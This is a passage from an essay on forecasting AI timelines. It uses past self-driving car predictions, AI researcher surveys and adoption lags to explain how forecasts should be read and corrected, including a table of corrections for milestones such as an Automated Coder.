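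Brin was therefore about three years too early for a first service and much further off for most of the country. Musk was wrong by many years. The main reason in both cases was the cars' limited ability, as engineers took longer than expected to make them handle rare situations safely.

Waymo took years to expand because it had to buy and equip cars, test them in each new city and obtain permits. Passengers' habits weren't the main obstacle. When Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, nearly 300,000 people had already signed up, and by spring 2025 the company was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

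Regulators also delayed the technology for safety reasons. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

Forecasters can also be too pessimistic. In his 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo predicted that self-driving cars would still seem far off in 2023. That was true in most cities, but people in Phoenix were already paying to ride in them.

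Self-driving cars are a useful comparison for AI that could kill someone, such as a system that prescribes drugs without a doctor, but a poor one for a coding agent. A programmer can use an agent that fails on a tenth of its tasks by checking its work and trying again, but nobody would ride in a car that failed on a tenth of its trips.

### What surveys ask about

Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Anyone who followed the instruction left inertia out of both answers, so the gap between the survey's two dates, 2047 and 2116, doesn't show that researchers expect adoption to take most of a century.

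The answers also changed a great deal within a year. In the 2022 survey, the median dates were 2060 for AI outperforming humans at every task and 2164 for automating every occupation. The medians in the next survey were 13 and 48 years earlier, which suggests that few respondents had thought hard about the exact year.

More recent surveys define their milestones better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

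AI could meet this standard before any employer used it, so slow adoption can't explain the panel's late dates unless the panel expects it to slow AI development too. The panel also answered before METR's study of Anthropic and most of the year's results in mathematics. Patel shortened his timeline considerably after seeing that evidence, and some of the panel may have done the same.

### Reasons for still expecting long timelines

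Most reasons for expecting AGI late concern AI's abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. They may think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close AI is to doing real jobs. If so, a year of record scores would not shorten their timelines, and they would need to see AI do unfamiliar work well without special preparation.

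Forecasters with short timelines also allow for long ones. Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. He had explained in the AI Futures Project's December post that he made his dates later than the model's because the model might contain unknown mistakes and developers might run short of training data. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050.

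Forecasts also depend on assumptions about the last few per cent of a job. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model in which AI approaches full automation of AI research but never reaches it. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is ten times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The 2032 date was deliberately cautious, since the model also ruled out any natural acceleration in the growth of task lengths.

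Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are harder to score than those of any of these forecasters. When people from the AI Futures Project ask them what the world will look like in 2027, the two answer that it will be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who expect superintelligence. Their answer about 2027 can be correct even if an AI company builds a Superhuman AI Researcher that year, as long as few people's lives have changed by December. It therefore contradicts the shorter timelines less directly than it seems to.

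### Correcting a forecast for slow adoption

A forecaster who has left out slow adoption should add a lag to some dates and leave others alone:

| Milestone | Correction |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder or Superhuman AI Researcher | None, because the AI company is the user |
| AI that beats top experts in every field | Only the delay, if any, from developers lacking money or practice |
| Most firms use AI for a certain kind of work | Add the time it takes to spread after a product goes on sale |
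| World output grows by 20 to 30% a year | Add the time to spread, and the time firms need to reorganise |
| AI companies reach a certain revenue | None if the forecast extends past revenue, which already includes the lag |

When the laboratory date and the adoption lag are both uncertain, adding their medians can give too early a median date for adoption. A forecaster might think that a laboratory is equally likely to have some ability in 2028, 2032 or 2045, and that most firms will then need 3, 8 or 20 years to adopt it, also with equal probability. The middle values add up to 2040. But if the lag doesn't depend on the laboratory date, there are nine equally likely combinations, and their median is 2048. The median is later than 2040 because the late laboratory date and the long lag are much further from the middle values than the early date and the short lag are.

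The AI Futures Project's recent dates need a separate correction, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If someone thinks that, without a slowdown, there is a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and that there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%.
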